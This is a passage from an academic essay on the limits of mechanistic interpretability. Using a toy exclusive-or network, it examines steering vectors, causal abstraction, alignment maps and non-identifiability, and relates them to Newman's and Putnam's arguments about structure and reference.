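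The remedy also relies on a description of what the states are supposed to be, because the researcher must decide which natural state the patched (0,1) should resemble. Different descriptions of the same network lead to different results. If h1 counts how many inputs are on, the researcher needs a natural state in which exactly one input is on and both are on, which is impossible. If h1 only registers that at least one input is on, then the input (1,1) qualifies, and the penalty would pull the patched state towards (2,1), where the output is 0.

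### Steering and control

Steering adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h, written do(h := h + αv). Researchers usually compute v by taking two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as politeness, and subtracting the average activation on one set from the average on the other.

For the exclusive-or network, subtracting the activation for (0,1) from the one for (1,1) gives (2,1) − (1,0) = (1,1). Adding this vector lowers the output by 1 on every input, but so does adding (−1,0), which only changes h1, or (0,0.5), which only changes h2. The effect on the output therefore can't show which of these vectors, if any, corresponds to a variable inside the network. On the input (0,1), the first vector produces the state that the network normally has on (1,1), and the second produces the one it has on (0,0). The output is 0 in both cases, so it can't be used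 to tell the two states apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that large models have the same problem. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly a matrix multiplied by the change. If the matrix maps some directions to zero, adding those directions to a steering vector has no effect. They tested two models on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector usually made little difference to the trait in the output. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects despite pointing in very different directions, in one case about 123 degrees apart.

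These experiments are less conclusive than the toy example. The mathematical argument treats one prompt at a time, and a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. In some tests the average difference exceeded the threshold Venkatesh and Kurapath had set for calling it negligible. Similar results from two vectors are only interesting if each vector has a substantial effect on its own. Still, their general point seems right, because successful steering doesn't establish which direction the network itself uses.

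Failure at steering doesn't show that a concept is missing, either. Subtracting the activation for (0,0) from the one for (1,1) gives (2,1), a direction that separates the two inputs perfectly but has no effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly reports that in the language model Gemma-2-2B, five kinds of factual information were present in a middle layer where steering had no effect, and steering worked only in a later layer. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) even describes directions that indicate a concept's presence but suppress it when researchers steer with them.

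Geometry is one reason it is hard to steer one concept without affecting others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing along one will affect others.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that steering identifies a way to control the network. To show that the network has a variable for the concept, they would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, affects only a limited part of the activation space, and combines as expected with the rest of the computation. Further interventions can test each of these.

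### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pictures as rungs of a ladder, and evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer questions on the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request:

- Association asks whether certain activations go along with refusal, or whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If so, refusal is readable from the activations, but the model may not be using them to decide.
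- Intervention asks whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, or whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y). If so, the researcher can affect refusal under the conditions she tested. She may not have found the only mechanism, or one that holds up against new ways of tricking the model.
- A counterfactual question is about a single case. Given that the model complied with this particular harmful prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? The answer need not apply to any other prompt.

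Ablation, patching and steering normally give evidence on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues say the third rung is much harder to reach because it requires a model of what would have stayed the same. This seems too strict for the exclusive-or network. "If h2 had been 0 on the input (1,1), the output would have been 2" is a counterfactual, and anyone can check it by rerunning the network with h2 set to 0, since nothing in the network is hidden or random. Ahmad and colleagues similarly treat language models as deterministic causal systems in which the prompt is the only outside influence.

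The worry is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts. Suppose someone asks what the model would have done if it had taken a harmful request to be harmless. She has to decide which activations would have been different and which would have stayed the same, and complete access to the network's weights doesn't settle that.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers to see whether published claims match their evidence. They rated each claim's method and wording separately, assigning a rung to each. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as the third rung. In 53.5% of cases, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. The gap was usually one rung, but for 12.4% of claims it was two, as when researchers train a classifier to read something from the activations and conclude that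 the model "encodes" it. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

The audit has serious limits. Language models did the classifying, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Fact-checking against the original papers covered 43 of the claims, and the sample wasn't designed to be representative of the field. The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as convention. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured how a reader could take the wording, and that a gap doesn't mean the finding is wrong.

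Putting "represents" on a ladder of causal claims is also questionable, because it is still disputed whether causal facts determine what a state represents. A claim could be on the same rung of Pearl's ladder as its evidence and still attribute content to a state that no one had shown it to have.

### Choices made before anyone writes a label

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a patching experiment needs two inputs, a place to patch, and a number that measures the behaviour. People choose all of these, often using their own concepts.

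The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can detect. In the exclusive-or network, comparing (1,1) with (0,1) gave a vector that lowers the output, while comparing (1,1) with (0,0) gave one that has no effect. With language models, researchers often start from a word, such as "honesty", and write some honest prompts and some dishonest ones to compare. If the honest prompts happen to be more formal, the result could just as well be called a "formality" vector. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a label applies to a feature together with a set of prompts, and recommend trying other sets in which the honest prompts are no more formal than the dishonest ones. This can expose a wrong label, but only if someone has thought of formality as a possible explanation.

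The output measure matters in a similar way. The yes-or-no rule treated −1 and 0 as the same answer and so concealed the strange state. A researcher who measures the margin between "Mary" and "John" assumes that the heads' job involves names, and she might miss an effect on punctuation. Gong and colleagues assumed less by measuring changes across all possible next tokens, without telling their method which name was right. They found the backups nearly as well as a measure that used the names, scoring 0.941 against 0.971, where 1 is perfect. Their experiment still relied on the names at an earlier stage, when people wrote the prompts and identified the main heads.

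Researchers must also decide how much of the network to alter at once, because the choice affects the result. Patching h1 alone gave 2, patching h2 alone gave −1, and patching both gave 0. In a large model the unit might be a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction, and some methods use a human concept to define it. Millière and Buckner describe one such method, which tests whether a language model uses grammatical number. The researcher trains a classifier to tell singular from plural words by their activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. If the model's performance then gets worse, she concludes that the model was using information about number. She doesn't need to interpret the part she removed, because she used the labels "singular" and "plural" to find it.

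Ahmad and colleagues chose their components from the weights alone, before running any interventions. This does not avoid the problem, because they looked for components that promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity, such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". They note that a component need not be legible in this way. Their search would have missed a component that had the same effect without favouring any recognisable word.

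## Whether interventions pick out one algorithm

Two networks can give the same answer to every input by different steps. For example, two networks might both add three numbers, a, b and c, but one adds a and b first while the other adds b and c first. A researcher can't tell them apart by querying them, but she can by patching, provided she knows where each network keeps its intermediate sum. To patch a network, she runs it on a base input, (1,2,3), replaces the intermediate sum with the one from a source input, (4,5,7), and lets the calculation finish.

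| | a + b first | b + c first |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate sum on the base input | 3 | 5 |
| Intermediate sum on the source input | 9 | 12 |
| Output after the swap | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

This result settles how the calculation is organised, even if the researcher doesn't know whether the numbers are prices or ages. But one test isn't always enough. A network that added a and c first would also output 13 (11 + 2). Using (2,4,6) as the source distinguishes all three algorithms, because they then output 9, 11 and 10.

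A swap like this is called an interchange intervention when the researcher makes it in both the network and an algorithm she thinks the network follows. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A wrong algorithm can still score above zero. For example, the two adding networks agree whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. A network can also get every ordinary input right but fail some of the swaps, as the Stanford AI Lab post notes. The post also describes training a network until its outputs under these swaps match a chosen algorithm's.

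If the network and the algorithm agree under every matched intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. So intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as intervening on the algorithm directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on this to say what it takes for any physical system to implement a computation.

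### Choosing how to carve up a layer

In the simplest case, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built example for a task from animal psychology, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are of the same kind, either both matched or both mismatched. For the first pair, x1 and x2, one neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and another ReLU(x2 − x1). Their outputs are equal only when x1 and x2 are the same, so together the two neurons encode the variable "the first pair matches".

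Trained networks are seldom this tidy. When Geiger and others studied a network trained on the same task, they found no groups of neurons that fitted the obvious algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the results). The algorithm did fit after they rotated the activation space, so that each variable lay along new axes that combined the activations of many neurons.

A function that redescribes a layer in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be one-to-one so that the researcher can convert an activation to the new coordinates, swap one, and convert back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs. But she has still trained the map to pass this kind of test, so a high score is partly evidence about the map.

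Whether interventions pick out one algorithm depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows. For example, a network might add three numbers, a, b and c, in a single step. One neuron, p, holds the sum, and the output copies it. Two other neurons, q and r, hold copies of a and c and affect nothing.

- If each variable must be a group of neurons, neither of the two-step algorithms fits. Swapping p gives 16, and swapping only q or r changes nothing.
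- If linear maps are allowed, p − r can be a coordinate, and it equals a + b. The researcher sets it to 9, its value on the source, and leaves r at 3. Converting back makes p equal to 12, as the first algorithm predicts.
- She could equally use p − q, which equals b + c. Setting it to 12 and leaving q at 1 makes p equal to 13, as the second algorithm predicts.

Both algorithms score 100% on every possible pair of inputs, even though the network follows neither. Checking for states outside the network's normal range wouldn't help, because the first swap produces the same state as the input (1,8,3). If the researcher allows only rotations, both algorithms fail again.

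Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case. A circuit checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from whether the other two values agree. A one-to-one recoding therefore turns the circuit into one that compares both pairs. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and say that the choice of class should depend on what we want from computational explanations. This seems right, but it means that the claim "the network implements this algorithm" is incomplete unless it specifies the class. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also doesn't show where in the network each variable is. Showing this requires a further correspondence between particular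 blocks of the network and particular variables.

### Thousands of explanations for exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many explanations pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, because it was small enough to search exhaustively.

First they looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that still give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Then they tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by finding gates whose values were consistent with the activations of the circuit's neurons. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

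They also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to the places in the network that might implement it. A network of this depth could follow any of 56 formulas for exclusive-or. They tested two and found 159 perfect matches, not counting any that a broader match already covered. Both algorithms had at least one match with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The search treated matches that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as the same, so these swaps did not add to the count.

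The figure of 45,543 is less damaging to interventions than it looks, because Méloux and colleagues got it by deleting parts of the network and comparing activations on ordinary runs, without swapping intermediate values. The 159 matches are the relevant ones. Even for these, exclusive-or offers few cases where rival algorithms could give different results, since it has only four inputs (apart from some added noise) and so only sixteen pairs of base and source.

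The small exclusive-or network with neurons h1 and h2 shows how this happens. h1 could be counting the inputs that are on, or only registering whether any is on. Both accounts pass all sixteen tests for each neuron if the researcher applies the yes-or-no rule to the output. If she records the output number itself, the results distinguish the two accounts. Moving h1's value from (1,1) into (0,1) gives 2, as the first account predicts, while the second predicts 1. More detailed measurements would therefore remove some of this ambiguity.

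Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

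Nobody can count valid circuits this way in a large language model. The closest Méloux and colleagues came was a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contain 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### How a flexible map can match any algorithm

A more general result comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if any one-to-one alignment map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The swaps in question are the usual ones, in which each new value comes from a run on some other input. The proof makes five assumptions:

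- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of all finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
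- The network does the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for newly initialised transformers (the kind of network behind most language models). They concede that the third can fail in principle, though language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice.

The proof is easiest to follow with the adding network. Say that a researcher wants to show that it adds a and b first.

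1. Since every input has its own activation, an activation works like a serial number for the input.
2. There are only countably many of these serial numbers, and a single real-valued coordinate has room for all of them. So she can choose a map under which each new coordinate identifies the input all by itself. She picks one coordinate and names it S. Anyone with a lookup table can read a + b from it.
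3. She now swaps S from (4,5,7) into the run on (1,2,3). The result is a mixture, in which S identifies the source and the other coordinates identify the base. No input produces this mixture, so she is still free to decide which activation it converts back to.
4. The mixture contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer, which is 12. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 12, and so does every activation close enough to it. That gives her uncountably many to choose from. There are only countably many mixtures, so each of them can have its own unused activation.
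5. She has the map convert the mixture to one of these activations, and the network duly outputs 12. If she had wanted to show that it adds b and c first, she would have picked an activation that gives 13.

She repeats this for each layer that holds a variable. By the end, the map contains the whole algorithm as a giant lookup table, and the test provides almost no information about the network.

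A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used reversible neural networks as the flexible maps and tested them on the names task, which is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the two names recur and uses it to choose between them. The maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. The theorem assumes that a model can do the task, but these models haven't learned anything and can't do it, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map scored over 80% on a randomly initialised network.

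One exception was a proposed algorithm for the pairs task that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the identity of the first object seemed to be present in the activations. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. So although the theorem covers any algorithm, the maps researchers can train today don't quite cover them all.

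### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The obvious reply is to rule out nonlinear maps like these. Most researchers allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks store information along directions in activation space.

There is some evidence for this. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the names task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's ability, which is how a good test should behave. Still, Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

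Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables in areas such as arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and sentiment. As of 2025 they knew of no non-linear causal variable found in a pretrained large language model. But the listed studies assumed linearity, so while their success is good evidence that linear maps often work, it is weak evidence that there are no non-linear variables. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use a non-linear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position.

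Linear maps are also too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear map can pass the test by joining two unrelated directions, if one separates the inputs into two groups and the other controls the output. The groups must also be far enough apart relative to the spread within each. Likewise, in the one-step adding network, r tells the inputs apart and p controls the output.

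They demonstrated this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They trained a map made of a rotation and a small linear adjustment to just two coordinates. When they used this map to swap in the value from a sentence about a woman, the language model Pythia-1b favoured plural verbs, as though it followed the rule.

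Nobody would seriously have proposed that rule, but a published benchmark had treated the second case as plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. A language model might have a variable for this too. If it does, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has nothing to carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

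Further experiments cast doubt on it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. When they ran the same check on the genuine English rule for singular and plural subjects, the two directions lined up. Removing the entire plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that backup components might have made up for the loss, so this doesn't quite prove that the model never uses the plane. They could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which makes little sense if that direction is part of the ordinary procedure for carrying.

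This gives defenders of experiments some support, because more interventions exposed the misleading result of an interchange test. But one of the two grounds for calling the directions unrelated was that a subject's gender has nothing to do with the number of its verb. Someone who couldn't read the model's inputs wouldn't know this fact about English, and would have to rely on the other ground, which is whether moving along one direction affects what the other direction does.

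Researchers could allow only rotations, which failed on the carry and were much less consistent on the verbs, but they would need some reason to think that networks store their variables at right angles to everything else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Simplicity and new inputs

One could penalize complicated maps instead of banning them. The results on Pythia suggest that this would measure something real about the model. In the untrained model, only the more complex maps reached perfect accuracy on the names task. As training went on, maps with two layers and even one layer eventually did too, presumably because the model was doing more of the computation itself.

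It is hard to decide how much to penalize a map for being complicated. If a simple map scores 92% and a complicated one 99%, no principle determines which is better evidence. Researchers ran into the same problem in an earlier debate about probes, the classifiers they train to read information from activations, and never resolved it. The simplicity of the explanation itself is no easier to use as a criterion. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss a quite different account of a network because it has one more node, and they report that sparsity didn't single out any explanation in their experiments.

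Geiger and colleagues offer the best argument for simplicity, which is that people who habitually attribute simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better. Researchers could test this. They also link simplicity to error. If a network gives one wrong answer, the algorithm that matches it perfectly has the mistake built in, so we can say the network got something wrong only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that matches it slightly less well. This reason for wanting simplicity has nothing to do with accuracy, but it doesn't show that the simpler algorithm is the true one.

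A more straightforward test is to use new inputs. A lookup table should fail on any input it doesn't contain, and when Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. This reply rests on evidence and requires no theory about how networks store information.

But it depends heavily on what counts as new. The perfect scores on untrained models were also on sentences the map had never seen, and only changing the names exposed the problem. The false rule about women and plural verbs also worked on held-out sentences. In the adding network, p − r gives the right answer for every possible set of numbers. Testing for generalisation is therefore a good way to detect maps that have memorised their examples, but a much worse way to detect simple maps that connect the wrong things.

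### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Many of the explanations may be minor variations on one another, in which case the counts exaggerate the disagreement. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, investigated this in five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran an automated circuit search three times in each condition, finding 75 circuits in total.

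The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. This does not establish that the models handle rare and common words differently, because connections that the search had found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks more or less arbitrarily from a large set of equivalent subnetworks.

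A result like this could mean only that the tests can't detect differences, so the researchers built a control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised list after another. In six of these, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the tests detected the difference. The main finding still doesn't cover differences at particular token positions or among the features inside a component, and the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

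This partly answers the worry about the 85 circuits for exclusive-or, since many of them may be equivalent in the same way. It doesn't help in cases where two distinct algorithms both score 100%, or where the map itself creates the match.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. For each model, they make variants by altering components that don't matter for the task. If a model's activations are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants, the two models probably share an algorithm. They score this comparison from 0 to 1.

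They tested it on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 variants. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the names task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family.

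This suggests that researchers can learn something about how a network is organised without using labels. But the method measures resemblance by how well a linear function converts one model's activations into the other's. It therefore assumes linearity, like the methods it is meant to improve on, although here researchers could test that assumption on networks with known algorithms.

### Accepting several explanations

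Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be unreasonable to require a single explanation of a network. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions, and physicists accept both. If two accounts of a network both let people predict and control it, researchers could likewise keep both and use whichever is more convenient.

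This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, and physicists know how to convert one into the other. Rival explanations of a network usually agree only on the tests that someone has run. The carry variable in Llama is useful for changing an answer by ten, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model makes mistakes when it carries, because the model can add almost as well without it.

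The reply also helps least with assigning meanings, which is the job a bilingual text does. In one account of the adding network, p − r is the sum of the first two numbers. In another, p − q is the sum of the last two, and in a third, q and r have no role. An engineer might accept all three, but someone who wants to say what each state stands for can't, because the accounts differ on which states there are.

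## Whether causal structure fixes what its parts stand for

A researcher who had ruled out every rival algorithm and knew exactly how a network was organised might still not know what its states stand for. The exclusive-or network is a good test case because it is only three lines of arithmetic, and we already know everything about how it works.

So far its 1s have meant "true" and its 0s "false", but this is only a convention, and someone else could read them the other way round.

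| Input (x1, x2) | h2 | y | Reading 1 as true | Reading 0 as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | h2 false, output false | h2 true, output true |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | h2 false, output true | h2 true, output false |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | h2 false, output true | h2 true, output false |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | h2 true, output false | h2 false, output true |

If 1 means true, the network computes exclusive-or, and h2 is "and" because it is true only when both inputs are true. If 0 means true, the network computes equivalence, which is true exactly when the inputs agree, and h2 is "or" because it is false only when both inputs are false.

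Experiments on the network can't decide between these readings. Setting h2 to 0 on the input (1,1) changes the output from 0 to 2, which the yes-or-no rule treats like a 1. One reader says that both inputs were true, and that without the "and" signal the output wrongly indicated that only one was. The other says that both inputs were false, and that with "or" wrongly set to true the output indicated that they differed. Both have a consistent translation for every number, so they will agree about the result of any other ablation or patch but still disagree about what it means. This relabelling changes what people take the states to stand for but leaves every causal fact the same. Every logic circuit, whatever its size, has a second reading, because exchanging true and false turns every "and" gate into an "or" gate and vice versa.

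Facts outside the network could settle the matter. Suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors. If each detector sends a 1 when it senses smoke, then h2 is 1 when both sense smoke. If each sends a 1 while the air is clear, then h2 is 1 when neither senses smoke. This difference has practical consequences, so it isn't just a matter of notation, and holding a smouldering match under a detector would show which reading is right. A defender of experiments can fairly point out that this test is also an intervention, but it is an intervention on the detector, by someone who already knows what smoke is.

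### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers came across this problem long before neural networks existed. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. His example is a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines are nothing like people and the relation of knowing someone.

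Suppose four people each know exactly two of the others, so that their map is a ring. Any four things form a ring under *some* relation, so saying that these four do tells us nothing about them. For example, we can list the pairs spoon–cloud, cloud–violin, violin–Mars and Mars–spoon, and count two things as related if their pair is on the list. We can construct a relation this way for any structure, provided there are enough things. So if Russell knew only that some relation gave the world a certain structure, he knew only how many things there were.

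Excluding relations that are only lists of pairs doesn't help much. Newman called these relations fictitious, meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He imagined four events called a, α, β and γ, and wanted a relation that linked a to each of the others and linked no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it isn't fictitious. To exclude it as silly, one has to say that only important relations count, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they link. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as that of two events being causally next to each other.

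The same worry applies to claims that a network represents something because its activations have the same pattern as that thing. If the interpreter may look at the activations before choosing which relation outside the network to compare them with, she can always find one that matches.

### Proxy functions and permutations

W. V. Quine made a related argument about whole theories. He used what he called a proxy function, which assigns each object a counterpart that no other object shares. For example, the counterpart of each thing could be the rest of the universe. "Fido" would then name everything except Fido, and "is a dog" would apply to the counterpart of each dog. "Fido is a dog" would be true in exactly the same cases as before. If one reinterprets all the other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value, and nobody can detect the change from which sentences people accept.

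One might hope that interventions would do better, because they show what happens in circumstances that would not otherwise have come about. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows why this isn't enough. He defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose reference depends on the circumstances:

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees.
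- If some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks.

No cherry is on a quark, so "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly those possible situations in which a cat is on a mat. No change in circumstances can therefore make one sentence true and the other false.

Nobody thinks that "cat" sometimes refers to cherries. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument and treats it as we would treat a proof that there are no people. We know that something is wrong with it and can learn from finding out what. The obvious lesson is that something other than the pattern of true sentences has to fix what words refer to. For a network, it would have to be something other than its internal pattern of causes and effects.

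The exclusive-or case is harder to dismiss than Putnam's because both of its readings are ordinary. A reply that rules out readings involving cherries and quarks may not decide between "both detectors sense smoke" and "neither does".

### Telling variables apart without naming them

Causal representation learning, a branch of statistics that tries to recover the hidden causes of data, has a precise version of this limit. It assumes that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, and it tries to invert g.

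Suppose a room has a lamp and a heater that both affect each of two instruments. With brightness b and temperature t, the instruments read s1 = b + t and s2 = b − t. A statistician sees only the readings and doesn't know these formulas. Someone then changes only the lamp during one batch of readings and only the heater during another, without telling her which is which. In one batch the two readings rise and fall together, and in the other they move in opposite directions. If she assumes that the instruments combine the variables linearly, she can now compute s1 + s2, which depends only on the lamp, and s1 − s2, which depends only on the heater.

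She has separated the variables, but she can't say which of them is light. She could also have listed them in the other order, or multiplied one by −5, and explained the data equally well. The usual way to write this is

ĉ = PDc

where ĉ is what she recovers, P puts the variables in some order, and D multiplies each by a number other than zero. This is what identifiability up to reordering and rescaling means. A negative multiplier exchanges hot and cold, much as the second reading of the exclusive-or network exchanges true and false.

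According to Joshi and colleagues, results like this typically require data from several interventions on the hidden variables. These interventions change the lamp itself, whereas patching an activation is more like changing the reading on an instrument. Other results rely on natural variation or on assumptions such as sparsity, meaning that only a few of the variables matter at any one time.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the activations of trained networks. It argues that if a network learns to classify its inputs perfectly, and certain other assumptions hold, its activations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables. If the variables are also sparse enough, researchers can undo the mixing, again without knowing which variable is which. Variable 42 might be the presence of an elephant, but nothing in the mathematics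 connects 42 with elephants. So Klindt and colleagues add a final step, measuring how interpretable the recovered variables are to people. In one established test, annotators see a group of words picked out by a variable, plus one that doesn't belong, and use their own knowledge of which words go together to find the odd one out. In an earlier study that Klindt and colleagues cite, annotators succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time with sparse ones.

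### Where the supervision goes

The annotators' judgements are an example of what Joshi and colleagues call relocated supervision. Such supervision is also present in the kinds of variation a method relies on. Their example is a method that compares pairs of texts and recovers whatever varies between them. If sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, the method won't recover them separately.

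Suppose every film review in the data is favourable and every restaurant review is hostile. A recovered variable could then stand for "film" or "favourable", and more data of the same kind would not show which. A hostile film review would begin to distinguish the two. The easiest way to get one is to ask for it, but that requires already having both concepts.

I would not put much weight on this part of the argument, though, because nobody has to ask.

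A large collection of reviews will include some hostile film reviews even if nobody looked for them, and a method that samples pairs at random can use them. But nobody has explained how such a method could name the variable it finds. Joshi and colleagues write that a variable's meaning "gets fixed" once the variable is the same in every equally good solution. That is true in the sense that different researchers will find the same variable, but they could all find it without knowing that it is about films.

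### Causal relations as more than lists of pairs

Newman's example of the spoon and the violin works because the relation can be any list. But a researcher studying a network knows which relation she means, namely that changing one number changes another by a certain amount, and she can check it. This meets Newman's demand for direct knowledge of at least one relation, so his objection doesn't show that her knowledge of the network is trivial.

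Newman's objection may still be informative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two ways of reading it. On the first, Russell's structural knowledge amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, it is substantial knowledge of how things are related that leaves open which things they are. The second reading fits someone who knows everything about the exclusive-or network except what is attached to its inputs.

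*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) extends the reply to content. It argues that resemblance between a network's activations and some part of the world is trivial only if any relation counts. If the network uses the distances between activations, the resemblance can help determine what the activations represent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes a similar view and adds that the resemblance must help explain how the system succeeds at a task.

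Interventions are good at showing whether a model uses a resemblance between its activations and something else, but less good at showing what that something is. Williams discusses a study which found that language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, so that words for similar colours produce similar activations. The models might represent colours, or they might represent patterns in how people use colour words that happen to mirror the colours. Rearranging the activations would disrupt the models' answers in both cases.

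Deciding between them depends on what task the model succeeds at, which its internal structure alone does not settle. The exclusive-or network succeeds at detecting disagreement on one reading and agreement on the other. The reply therefore answers the charge of triviality, but it makes what the parts stand for depend on how the task is described.

### Natural properties

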